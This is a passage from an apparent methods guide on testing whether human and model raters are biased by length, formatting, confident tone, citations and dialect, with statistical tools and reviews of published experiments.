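Here $\alpha$ is the average rating of hedged answers, $a_i$ is how much better or worse raters find item $i$ than the average item, and $b_j$ is how lenient rater $j$ is. The shared shift is $\beta$, and the effect of tone differs from it by $s_i$ for item $i$ and by $t_j$ for rater $j$. Software estimates $\beta$ together with the standard deviations of the other terms. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum predicts the log-odds of a yes instead of the rating.

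Suppose there are $I$ items, $J$ raters and $N$ ratings, and every item and rater contributes equally to both tones. The variance of the estimated shift is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{J} + \frac{4\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding term. If the effect of tone varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the test has four items, the standard error cannot fall below 0.2 points, however many people rate them. With 100 items the limit is 0.04. The experiment by Goldberg and colleagues has a similar limitation, since its 458 evaluators judged only ten reviews.

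The estimate of $\sigma_t$ helps to tell a shared bias from one that a few raters hold strongly. An estimate close to zero means that most raters respond to tone in much the same way, while one that is large compared with $\beta$ means that they differ a great deal. The tester should also plot each rater's shift, because the usual mixed model assumes that these shifts follow a bell curve. A small group of extreme raters would not fit that assumption but would be easy to see in the plot.

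*Skewed Score* (2025) uses a related statistical model to analyse grading by language models. It estimates whether graders favour answers from particular systems and how much individual graders differ, and can include human scores for comparison.

### Testing many features

A tester who checks twenty features that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to groups of twelve tests, so each result needed a p-value below about 0.004 to count as significant.

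The correction becomes very strict as the number of tests grows. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported features, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05k/m$, where $k$ is its place in the list, and reports the corresponding feature and all those before it. This is a sensible way to choose which features get a follow-up test. The stricter correction is safer if the company would retrain its raters because of a single result.

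Both corrections have to cover every test the tester ran, including different measures of the same edit. If the tester tries the shift, the flip rate and $A$ for each feature and reports whichever is significant, the corrections have to include all three tests per feature.

### Showing that a feature has no effect

A shift that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Suppose a tester collects 94 ratings of answers in each of two tones, and raters accept half of the answers in both. The measured shift is zero, but a 90% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points, so the raters could still have a bias large enough to matter.

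To claim that tone has no meaningful effect, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. Before collecting the ratings, the tester chooses a margin, the largest shift that would not matter in practice. If the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin, the tester can conclude at the 5% level that the shift is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, acceptance rates near one half and a true shift of zero, the test needs about 1,700 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of passing.

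The margin should reflect how people will use the labels, because majority voting can enlarge a small shift. If 49% of raters accept a hedged claim and 51% accept the confident version, a majority of 25 raters will accept the hedged claim about 46% of the time and the confident one about 54% of the time, so a 2-point shift becomes an 8-point one.

A recent audit of hiring software shows that statistical significance does not always match practical importance. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a program that scores how well a résumé matches a job. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used language models to create 100 fictitious candidates for each of five jobs, then nine variants of each candidate with different signals of gender, age, residence, language and disability. They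 ran 90 evaluations and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Under thresholds they had set in advance, an average change in score of up to 0.02 counted as a pass.

For one variant, an older woman with a disability, the average score was 0.0074 higher than for a young man without one. Yashwant and colleagues had already decided that a shift within 0.02 was too small to matter, but 500 pairs of résumés were enough to make this one statistically significant after correction (p = 0.0032).

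Their passing criterion is weaker than an equivalence test because it uses only the average shift, not its uncertainty. An average shift of 0.01 with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.05 would pass, even though the true shift could be more than twice the threshold.

A small change in score also doesn't guarantee a small change in rank, which is what a recruiter sees. The same variant moved candidates by an average of 5.3 places out of 100, counting moves in both directions. This was just over the threshold of 5 and led to a recommendation to investigate. But all nine variants moved candidates by between 4.3 and 5.3 places on average. Since the edits were so different, the similar averages suggest that much of the movement may come from the rewriting itself. Ranking paraphrased résumés with no change of identity would show how much.

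## Length and formatting

Length is one of the simplest features to edit, because a tester can add words that only repeat what an item already contains. A trial at the NeurIPS 2022 conference tested how experienced human raters respond to reviews padded with text that contains almost nothing new.

### The trial of padded reviews

Goldberg and colleagues chose ten papers in areas that many of their participants knew well. They picked one review of each paper at random and wrote its padded version by hand. The 458 evaluators were 334 reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. Each evaluator received a paper they had not handled, so they had not seen the original review, and one version of the review, chosen at random. They knew the study was about review quality, but not that it concerned length.

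Two of the ten pairs are public. In one, the padded version opens with a promise of some context, then paraphrases the paper's abstract. It introduces each criticism with a phrase such as "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency". A closing paragraph repeats the main points and the ratings that the reviewer had already entered elsewhere on the form.

Padding raised the average overall score by 0.56 points on the seven-point scale, and the probability that a padded review outscored its original ($A$ in the previous section) was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). The average rose by 0.58 points among reviewers and 0.39 among meta-reviewers, but the confidence intervals for the two groups' values of $A$ overlap, so the trial doesn't show that the more senior meta-reviewers are less affected by padding.

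Evaluators also rated their agreement with four statements about the review, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Shift | Probability that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| It covers all the required aspects | +0.83 | 0.71 |
| It gives constructive feedback | +0.37 | 0.60 |
| Its evaluations are well supported | +0.31 | 0.59 |
| It shows adequate understanding of the paper | +0.25 | 0.57 |

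All four shifts remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Coverage moved most, by about a fifth of the scale's range, while the overall score moved by less than a tenth of its range.

### Whether the padding could have helped a reader

The wording of the evaluation form partly justifies the evaluators' ratings. The coverage criterion was whether the review comments adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. In the public originals, much of this comment is form entries such as "Soundness: 3 good". The padded versions turn these entries into sentences without adding information, but an evaluator who takes the form literally could decide that only the padded review *comments* on soundness. The largest shift in the trial, in coverage ratings, is therefore also the easiest to justify. The form also lists "a short and dismissive review" as an example of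 the lowest overall score, which gives evaluators a reason to consider length.

Repetition can also have some value. A final paragraph that collects the reasons for a recommendation may help a meta-reviewer with many papers to decide on, and numbered signposts make a list of criticisms easier to answer. But the padded reviews take nearly three times as long to read, and the evaluators already had the abstract in front of them.

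These defences don't work for the statement that a review's evaluations are well supported. Under the form's instructions, arguments should rest on the paper's content and subjective opinions should come with reasons. In the public pairs, the padding adds no reasons. In both versions, for example, the reason given for the complaint about training efficiency is that the method has to estimate a graph again at every step. Yet agreement that the evaluations were well supported rose by 0.31 points. This is smaller than the shift in coverage but better evidence of a bias. The rise for constructive feedback is nearly as hard to defend, because the padding adds no suggestions for improvement. However, politeness also counts under the form's instructions, and phrases like "in my opinion" may soften a criticism.

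### What ten reviews can show

The confidence interval above reflects uncertainty about the evaluators only, because Goldberg and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the evaluators for each review while keeping the same ten reviews. The result is strong evidence that padding raised the scores of these ten reviews on average. How far this result extends to other reviews depends on how much the effect varies between reviews.

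A rough calculation suggests that padding would still probably raise scores in general, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Suppose the effect varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, as large as the average shift. With ten reviews, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 0.56/√10, or about 0.18. Differences between evaluators raise it to about 0.20. A 95% confidence interval for the average effect on similar reviews would then run from roughly 0.1 to 1.0 points.

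This calculation treats the ten reviews as a random sample and can't account for the features they share. The originals were all around 200 to 300 words long, and the same padding might annoy evaluators in an 800-word review. The padding also followed one set of strategies, and the two public examples share stock phrases. Evaluators may have responded more to the signposts or the courteous tone than to length. A third version, with the signposts but without the repeated summaries, would help separate these explanations.

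### Longer reports and more citations

Outside experiments, longer reviews may well be better. Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, studied 58,093 publications with reviewers' reports recorded on Publons, a website where researchers get credit for reviewing. They kept one report per publication, excluded reports shorter than 200 words or longer than 3,000, and tested whether the length of the remaining 36,972 predicted how often other researchers cited the publication. Their nine statistical models controlled for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, funding, open access and international collaboration.

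Longer reports were modestly associated with more citations in eight of the nine models, though two of the eight results were significant only at the 10% level. Across all lengths, a report twice as long was associated with about 3% or 8% more citations, depending on the model. The increase was somewhat larger among reports of over 500 words. Among reports of fewer than 200 words, length did not predict citations.

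Maddi and Miotti interpret this as a sign that peer review works, because a longer report asks for more changes and the changes improve the paper. Another possible explanation is that reviewers write more about papers they find important, and those papers would attract more citations whatever the reviewers wrote. All the papers in the data had been accepted for publication, and researchers chose which reports to record on Publons, as Maddi and Miotti acknowledge.

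Even if their interpretation is right, it doesn't justify the scores in the NeurIPS trial. Copying the abstract into a review adds length without the work that usually produces it, and the review asks for no more changes than before. So length can be a useful sign of quality in ordinary reviews and still mislead an evaluator when someone pads the review. The evaluators had less excuse than a rater who must judge dates without looking them up, because they could see the repetition on the page.

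The distinction matters once people have a reason to add length. Goldberg and colleagues mention a survey of 30 research funders in which over 60% routinely evaluated the quality of all the reviews they received, and some conferences give awards for good reviewing, which reviewers could try to win by padding their reviews. The bias could also distort comparisons between human and machine reviewers. In an earlier study they cite, authors found reviews by GPT-4 more helpful than some human ones. If the model's reviews contained more filler, part of that advantage could have come from their length. Language models make filler almost effortless to produce, so length has probably become a weaker sign of effort since 2022.

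### Short answers against wrong ones

The padded reviews show that raters reward length, but they don't show how much accuracy raters would give up for it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had raters choose between answers that differed in length, factual errors and language errors. For each of 40 general questions, they had GPT-4 write the six kinds of answer in the table below, each in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. For the language errors, they told GPT-4 to write like an advanced or an intermediate learner of English. They checked every answer and edited those where GPT-4 had left out the intended errors. For a question about how to deal with stress, the correct answer recommends exercise and enough sleep, while the one with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

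The raters saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Together, 377 crowd workers compared every pair of answer kinds on every question in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200. The models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also served as judges.

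Wu and Aji summarised the choices with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. If one kind ends up $d$ points above another, its expected share of wins against it, counting ties as half, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%.

| Answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short | GPT-4, long | GPT-4, short |
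|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 | 1482 | 1096 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 | 1415 | 988 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 | 1206 | 851 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 | 861 | 710 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 | 1213 | 824 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 | 771 | 582 |

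Among the crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding several major factual errors lowered it by only 66. They would be expected to prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one about 58% of the time. The experts penalised major errors much more, by 270 points, and shortness by 133. GPT-4 also detected errors, but it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. It penalised bad grammar far more heavily than either group of people did.

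These results don't test whether ratings are invariant to length alone. GPT-4 wrote the short answers from scratch, so they contain less information, and a reader who wants advice on stress may reasonably prefer more. The instructions to the model judges also listed "level of detail" among the criteria. Wu and Aji cite that criterion in explaining why all their judges, human and model, tended to prefer longer answers. Length is therefore partly relevant to the ratings, and only the preference for long answers with serious errors looks clearly wrong.

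A second round of ratings is closer to a test of bias, because the raters judged accuracy (factual correctness and logical consistency), helpfulness and language separately. The long and short correct answers contained no factual errors, so length should have made little difference to the accuracy ratings, even if it made an answer more helpful. The table shows how far the long correct answers led the short ones.

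| Judge | Lead in helpfulness | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 62 | 93 |
| Experts | 229 | 140 |
| GPT-4 | 375 | 42 |

GPT-4 mostly distinguished between the two questions, but the crowd workers did not. If anything, they favored longer answers more strongly when asked about accuracy, which the instruction about detail can't easily explain. One possible reason is that people answered all three questions on one form, so a good impression of an answer's helpfulness could affect its accuracy score, while GPT-4 answered each question separately. Some raters may also have given longer answers credit for stating more correct facts. The experts' figures are less reliable because each kind of answer appears only about 33 times in a sample of 200 comparisons.

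### Longer explanations of the same answer

A better way to test length is to keep the answer fixed and vary only its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). They recorded each model's answer to a question, then prompted the model to explain it at three lengths and three levels of certainty, which made nine kinds of explanation. Participants estimated how likely the model's answer was to be correct. The experiment had 179 participants in three groups. Two groups saw multiple-choice questions from subjects such as science and the humanities, and the third saw trivia questions.

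Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People judged whether an answer was correct, and the answer was already fixed, so no explanation could change the correct label. This design avoids the main objection to Wu and Aji's comparison of short and long answers.

A longer explanation could still help a careful reader, because it may include a step that the reader can check. Checking it would justify more confidence in a right answer or less in a wrong one, but these changes should balance out. If readers are accurate on average, their average confidence equals the share of correct answers, which is the same for short and long explanations. If average confidence rises with length, it must be wrong for at least one of the lengths.

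The participants had little else by which to judge the answers. Steyvers and colleagues expected most of them to lack expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, and people without expertise score close to chance on such questions. The researchers also chose questions on which the models' accuracy was only between 50% and 63%. In a companion experiment with the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were correct, so lengthening those explanations would probably make people's estimates worse.

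### Filler and missing content

Raters who favour longer versions may be rewarding length itself, or they may be trying to reward completeness and failing to recognise filler. To tell which, a tester can add an edit that changes length and content together. Soumik did this with five model judges. In 50 *expansion pairs*, one answer was a longer rewrite of the other that added no facts. In 25 *truncation pairs*, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length.

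An unbiased judge should call the expansion pairs ties and choose the complete answer in the truncation pairs. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncation pairs. On the expansion pairs, however, Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer version more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o had almost no preference (−4), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter version (−12).

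Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansion pairs, and in 16 of the 50, the version it was supposed to lengthen came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every choice by actual length, which gets the direction right but mixes two different edits. The design would still be a useful addition to a trial with people. If the NeurIPS evaluators had also scored reviews with half the criticisms removed, researchers could compare the loss in score from missing content with the gain from padding.

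### Markdown and plain prose

Formatting can change how easily people read an answer without changing its words much. Chen and colleagues tested both people and models with changes to emojis and layout. Soumik compared markdown with plain prose by having two people and the same five model judges choose between versions of 30 answers.

| Judge | Markdown | Plain prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% |
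| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Soumik describes four of the models as nearly unanimous. That description seems too strong for Llama, at 73%, though Llama rated most of the remaining pairs as ties and chose plain prose only once.

The human figure is much less certain. One of the two readers chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. Soumik gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be between 44% and 70%. This margin covers only chance variation in 60 choices, not differences between readers. A tester would need about 400 independent choices to distinguish a true preference of 57% from an even split.

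The order of the versions also matters to the comparison. Soumik randomised it for the people, but the 30 pairs came from a set that always put markdown first. In a later check, each model judged all 50 pairs in that set in both orders. Averaged over both orders, the share of choices for markdown exceeded the share for prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude, 40 for Llama and 10 for GPT-4o. For the two people, the gap was 14 points, with a range from about −12 to 40. The first three models are far above that range, but Llama is at its upper edge.

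The models' preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but for creative writing Gemini favored it by 25 points and Claude had no preference. Soumik suggests that the models may be responding to a real advantage, since headings and lists help more in a technical answer than in a story. The human results are not broken down by subject, so we can't tell whether people follow the same pattern.

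Soumik asked the human raters which version they would prefer to read and use, so even a strong preference for markdown would not have been an error. A test for formatting bias in human raters would need a question whose correct answer does not depend on layout, such as whether every step in a calculation is correct.

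## Confident tone, technical language and citations

Rewriting an answer in a new tone without changing its content is difficult. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, avoided this problem by having language models write new answers in different styles. They then checked the answers for errors themselves and compared their findings for each style with those of crowd workers.

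### Errors that raters missed

In a preliminary study, one group of crowd workers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality scores most. Factual errors lowered them much less, either because people care less about accuracy or because they often don't notice the errors.

In the main experiment, five models responded to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Some requests came with a style instruction that the raters never saw. One was to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to answer assertively, as if very knowledgeable. A third was to use short, simple words, and a fourth was to use long words and technical terms.

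This produced 1,500 answers. One group of workers rated their quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. Because style might also affect how many errors an answer actually contained, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table gives the percentage of answers with an error, leaving out refusals. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the request, such as the article the model had to summarise.

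| Style instruction | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: Hosking and colleagues | Inconsistencies: workers | Inconsistencies: Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Technical language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about twice as many assertive answers as hedged ones, but the workers marked factual errors in about a third as many assertive as hedged answers. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught at most 9% of the factual errors in the assertive answers and 57% of those in the hedged ones.

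The workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for checking two answers. At the study's median rate of over £13 an hour, that covers less than three minutes. Lack of time may excuse missing the factual errors, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the inconsistencies, which the workers could find by comparing the answer with the text in front of them.

Technical language did not hide errors in the same way. The workers marked factual errors about equally often in simple and technical answers and, if anything, missed more of them in the simple ones.

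### Whether tone was the cause

The assertive answers were generated separately rather than by editing the hedged ones, so they made different claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, a model instructed to answer uncertainly wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. When instructed to answer assertively, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. The uncertain answer also claimed that distilling removes the alcohol, an error that a rater could catch without knowing anything about sloes. Some of the difference in missed errors may therefore come from how hard the errors were to spot.

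The instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the main analysis and found similar results when they included them. But excluding them may have made the remaining answers less comparable, because if models refused the requests they were least able to answer correctly, the remaining hedged answers were about easier topics.

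The hedged answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. This would explain why they contained fewer errors, and it may have made each error easier to find.

Nor did removing refusals make the answers equally relevant. Hosking and colleagues judged that 14.6% of the remaining hedged answers strayed from the topic, compared with 5.3% of the assertive ones. A rater who dislikes an answer for this reason may become readier to call it false. In the preliminary study, workers sometimes saw an answer that a model had written for a different request. They marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. (Some may have had a point, since a true description of one product becomes false if a reader takes it to describe another.)

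Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They knew what the experiment was testing, and nobody can hide an answer's tone from the person who checks it. If they expected assertive answers to conceal errors, they may have checked those answers more closely.

Their sample was also small. The percentages imply that they checked between 48 and 60 answers in each style after removing refusals, so about 6 hedged answers (12.5%) and 14 assertive ones (24.6%) had factual errors. That difference could be chance, but counts of 6 and 14 make it very unlikely that the hedged answers contained errors about three times as often as the assertive ones, which would have to be true if the workers spotted errors equally well in both tones. The comparison between the assertive answers and those with no style instruction is much weaker. The workers fell short by 22.3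 points for the assertive answers and 16.1 for those with no style instruction, and chance could easily produce that difference in samples of this size.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the crowd's labels were misleading. A company that relied on them would conclude that its assertive answers were more accurate than its hedged ones, when the reverse was more likely. The experiment gives weaker evidence that confident wording caused the crowd's mistake, because the answers also differed in length, topic and type of error.

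Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer sounded and how highly other workers rated its quality. This is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors, because there is no independent measure of quality to compare the ratings with. Good answers may sound more assertive, and the hedged answers were worse in other ways. The correlation is also harder to interpret because workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a well-argued answer deserves a high score for persuasiveness.

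If people reward assertiveness, training on their preferences could make models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, gave answers that sounded more assertive than the other models' answers with the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### When confidence should count

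A speaker is *calibrated* if their claims are true as often as their stated confidence implies. For example, 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence are true. A listener who ignores a calibrated speaker's confidence loses information.

Language models vary in how well their expressed confidence predicts whether they are right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to answer exam questions and express how sure they were. In English, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly confident answers, compared with 19% of all its answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 36% and 33%. Trusting confident answers more was therefore reasonable for GPT-4o but not for Llama, and a rater who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't tell whether its confidence is a reason to trust it more.

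An invariance test holds the claims and their truth fixed, so tone can't affect whether they are correct. It can still affect how useful the answer is, and the *Brier score* is one way to measure this. It gives the error of a stated probability $p$ as

$$(p - t)^2,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose that readers take the hedged wording to mean 60% confidence and the confident wording to mean 95%.

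| Wording | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Confident (95%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Confident wording improves a true answer and makes a false one much worse. On these figures, it is better on average only if more than 77.5% of the answers are true.

Rathi and colleagues also tested people on a task where confidence is relevant. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer for 66% of the strongly confident openings in English. People should consider a source's confidence when they decide whether to check it, so this reliance isn't in itself an error, but it becomes a problem when the confidence is unjustified.

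Two of the results can help in designing a test of tone. People relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly confident ones, so a test that compares only hedged and strongly confident versions could miss the one people rely on most. The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedges are more common, than in English.

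The hedge should also express the speaker's uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but the treaty was signed in 1648") rather than weaken the claim itself ("The treaty may have been signed in 1648").

### The same answers with confidence added or removed

*EMBER*, a test collection from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), varies how confident an answer sounds while keeping its claims the same. GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" into existing answers to factual questions, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. Model judges then compared each answer with a reference answer and decided whether it was correct. The table shows how often three of the five judges accepted answers written by GPT-4.

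| Judge | Answers | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Incorrect | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Correct | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Incorrect | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |

Hedging made GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B reject more answers, both correct and incorrect. GPT-4-turbo rejected slightly fewer. The judges had the reference answer, so they did not need to use tone as a cue.

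Nine people judged 100 of the answers under the same conditions, with three assigned to each tone. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* concludes that these phrases do not bias human judges.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this bias, though, because rejecting more correct answers lowers it and rejecting more incorrect ones raises it. If, out of 100 answers, hedging led people to reject five more correct ones and five more incorrect ones, their accuracy would stay the same while the share they accepted fell by 10 points. That share would have been a better measure. Still, most answers in the collection are correct, so a strong bias against hedging would probably have lowered accuracy noticeably.

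This result is compatible with that of Hosking and colleagues. People who can compare an answer with the correct answer don't need to judge it by its tone, whereas the crowd workers had to find errors on their own. To test this explanation, a researcher could give the correct answer to a random half of the raters and measure the effect of tone in each group.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 800 crowd workers who had no reference answer. Each saw a picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and an explanation of the verdict. Some explanations left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers randomly assigned each explanation hedged words such as "might", neutral words such as "likely", or confident words such as "definitely".

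The workers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission, compared with 15.5% of the clean explanations. Many workers were therefore reading the explanations and not just reacting to their tone.

Confident wording lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 38%. This supports the finding of Hosking and colleagues with a better design, because tone was assigned at random, independently of content. But the estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, so it shows that confident wording made people less likely to report errors in general, not that it made them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

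The edits in this experiment changed some claims. If the picture contains no knife, "There is definitely a knife in the picture" is a clearer error than "there is likely a knife". But this makes the result stronger, because accurate raters should have reported *more* errors in the confident explanations.

Tone had no detectable effect on how much the workers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. One possible reason is that people already have opinions about moral questions, unlike obscure historical dates, so they agree or disagree with a verdict however firmly a model explains it.

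Showing uncertainty doesn't always make people more sceptical. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, found that marking uncertainty on individual words increased people's agreement with the model. Showing it for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. The experiment varied how the model displayed its uncertainty, so it isn't a direct test of hedged prose, but it is evidence against a general rule that people mark down any answer that admits doubt. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people who have to find errors unaided report fewer of them when the wording is confident.

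### Citations

A citation can give readers good reason to trust an answer because they can check the source. In its summary of earlier experiments, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they do little to support the answer.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no links, one link or five, assigned at random. Some participants saw relevant links from a web search, while others saw unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

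Participants rated answers with links as more trustworthy than answers without them, but five links had no clear advantage over one. They gave lower trust ratings to answers with random links than to answers with relevant ones. They checked the links in only 193 of 1,976 answers, even though they only had to hover the mouse over a link to see its address.

The increase for relevant links isn't necessarily a bias, because a web page that matches an answer is some evidence for it, even if the reader doesn't open the page. A random link provides no such evidence, so the fairest test of bias compares random links with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random links raised trust. But their direct comparison covers only random links that participants had checked, and average trust was no higher with these links (7.55) than without any (7.73). People who check a link may already be suspicious,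 so random links could still raise trust among everyone else. Still, the evidence that random links raise trust is weaker than the evidence that links in general do.

The statistical test for the number of links also treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between ratings by the same person, the test statistic falls from 10.2 to about 2.8, just short of significance. Searching for the links also delayed the answer slightly, which is an off-target change.

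*Inside the Unfair Judge* tested model judges with a more controlled edit, in which a language model added only bracketed citation markers to the answers.

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues measured how often 60 people and a set of model judges changed their preference when an answer was edited. The four edits added invented references, factual errors, gendered content or decorative formatting. Combining the results into one score for how easily judges are swayed would be misleading, because a changed preference means something different for each edit. Adding a factual error makes an answer worse, so a judge who doesn't change their preference may have missed the error. If the question is which answer is more accurate, a judge who changes their preference because of decorative formatting has probably made a mistake. Gendered content may justify a lower rating for quality,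 but not for accuracy unless it makes a false claim.

An invented reference adds a false claim to an answer and doesn't make the other claims any truer. A rater who looks it up and finds it doesn't exist has good reason to lower the score. If raters prefer the answer with the invented reference, that is therefore clear evidence of bias, as with the padded reviews. If they prefer the answer without it, the tester should find out whether they checked the reference before calling the shift a bias.

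## Dialect and the apparent author

Raters often form an idea of who produced a text, and that idea can affect their ratings. A tester can measure this effect by keeping the content the same and changing signs of the author's identity, such as accent, dialect or name.

### One speaker in two languages

In 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues published a study of how students in Montreal judged speakers of English and French. Four bilingual men each recorded the same philosophical passage in both languages, and two other men recorded it once as filler. The listeners, who numbered 130 according to Kircher's *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (2014), heard all ten recordings, believed that each came from a different speaker, and rated each speaker on traits such as intelligence and dependability. This is called the *matched-guise technique* because each bilingual speaker appears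 in two guises.

Suppose a student rates one of the men 5 for intelligence when he speaks English and 2 when he speaks French. At least one of these ratings must be wrong, because the man is the same. Preston (1963) reports in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* that both English-speaking and French-speaking students rated speakers more favourably when they spoke English. A panel drawn equally from the two groups would therefore have had the same bias.

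Preston also noticed that the guises differed in more than language. All the English recordings sounded middle-class, but one man spoke a lower-class Canadian French and another spoke Parisian French. For a follow-up study, Preston chose four men and four women who sounded middle-class in both languages. Half spoke Canadian French and half spoke the French of France. A group of 172 students rated the speakers on 18 traits.

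The results were less simple than Lambert's. English-speaking students tended to rate the men higher in English but the women higher in French. French-speaking students mostly preferred English to Canadian French, but preferred European French to English. Significant differences between speakers were almost twice as common as those between languages, and two speakers of the same sex and type of French often produced opposite effects. Lambert's four speakers were therefore a narrow basis for a general conclusion about English and French.

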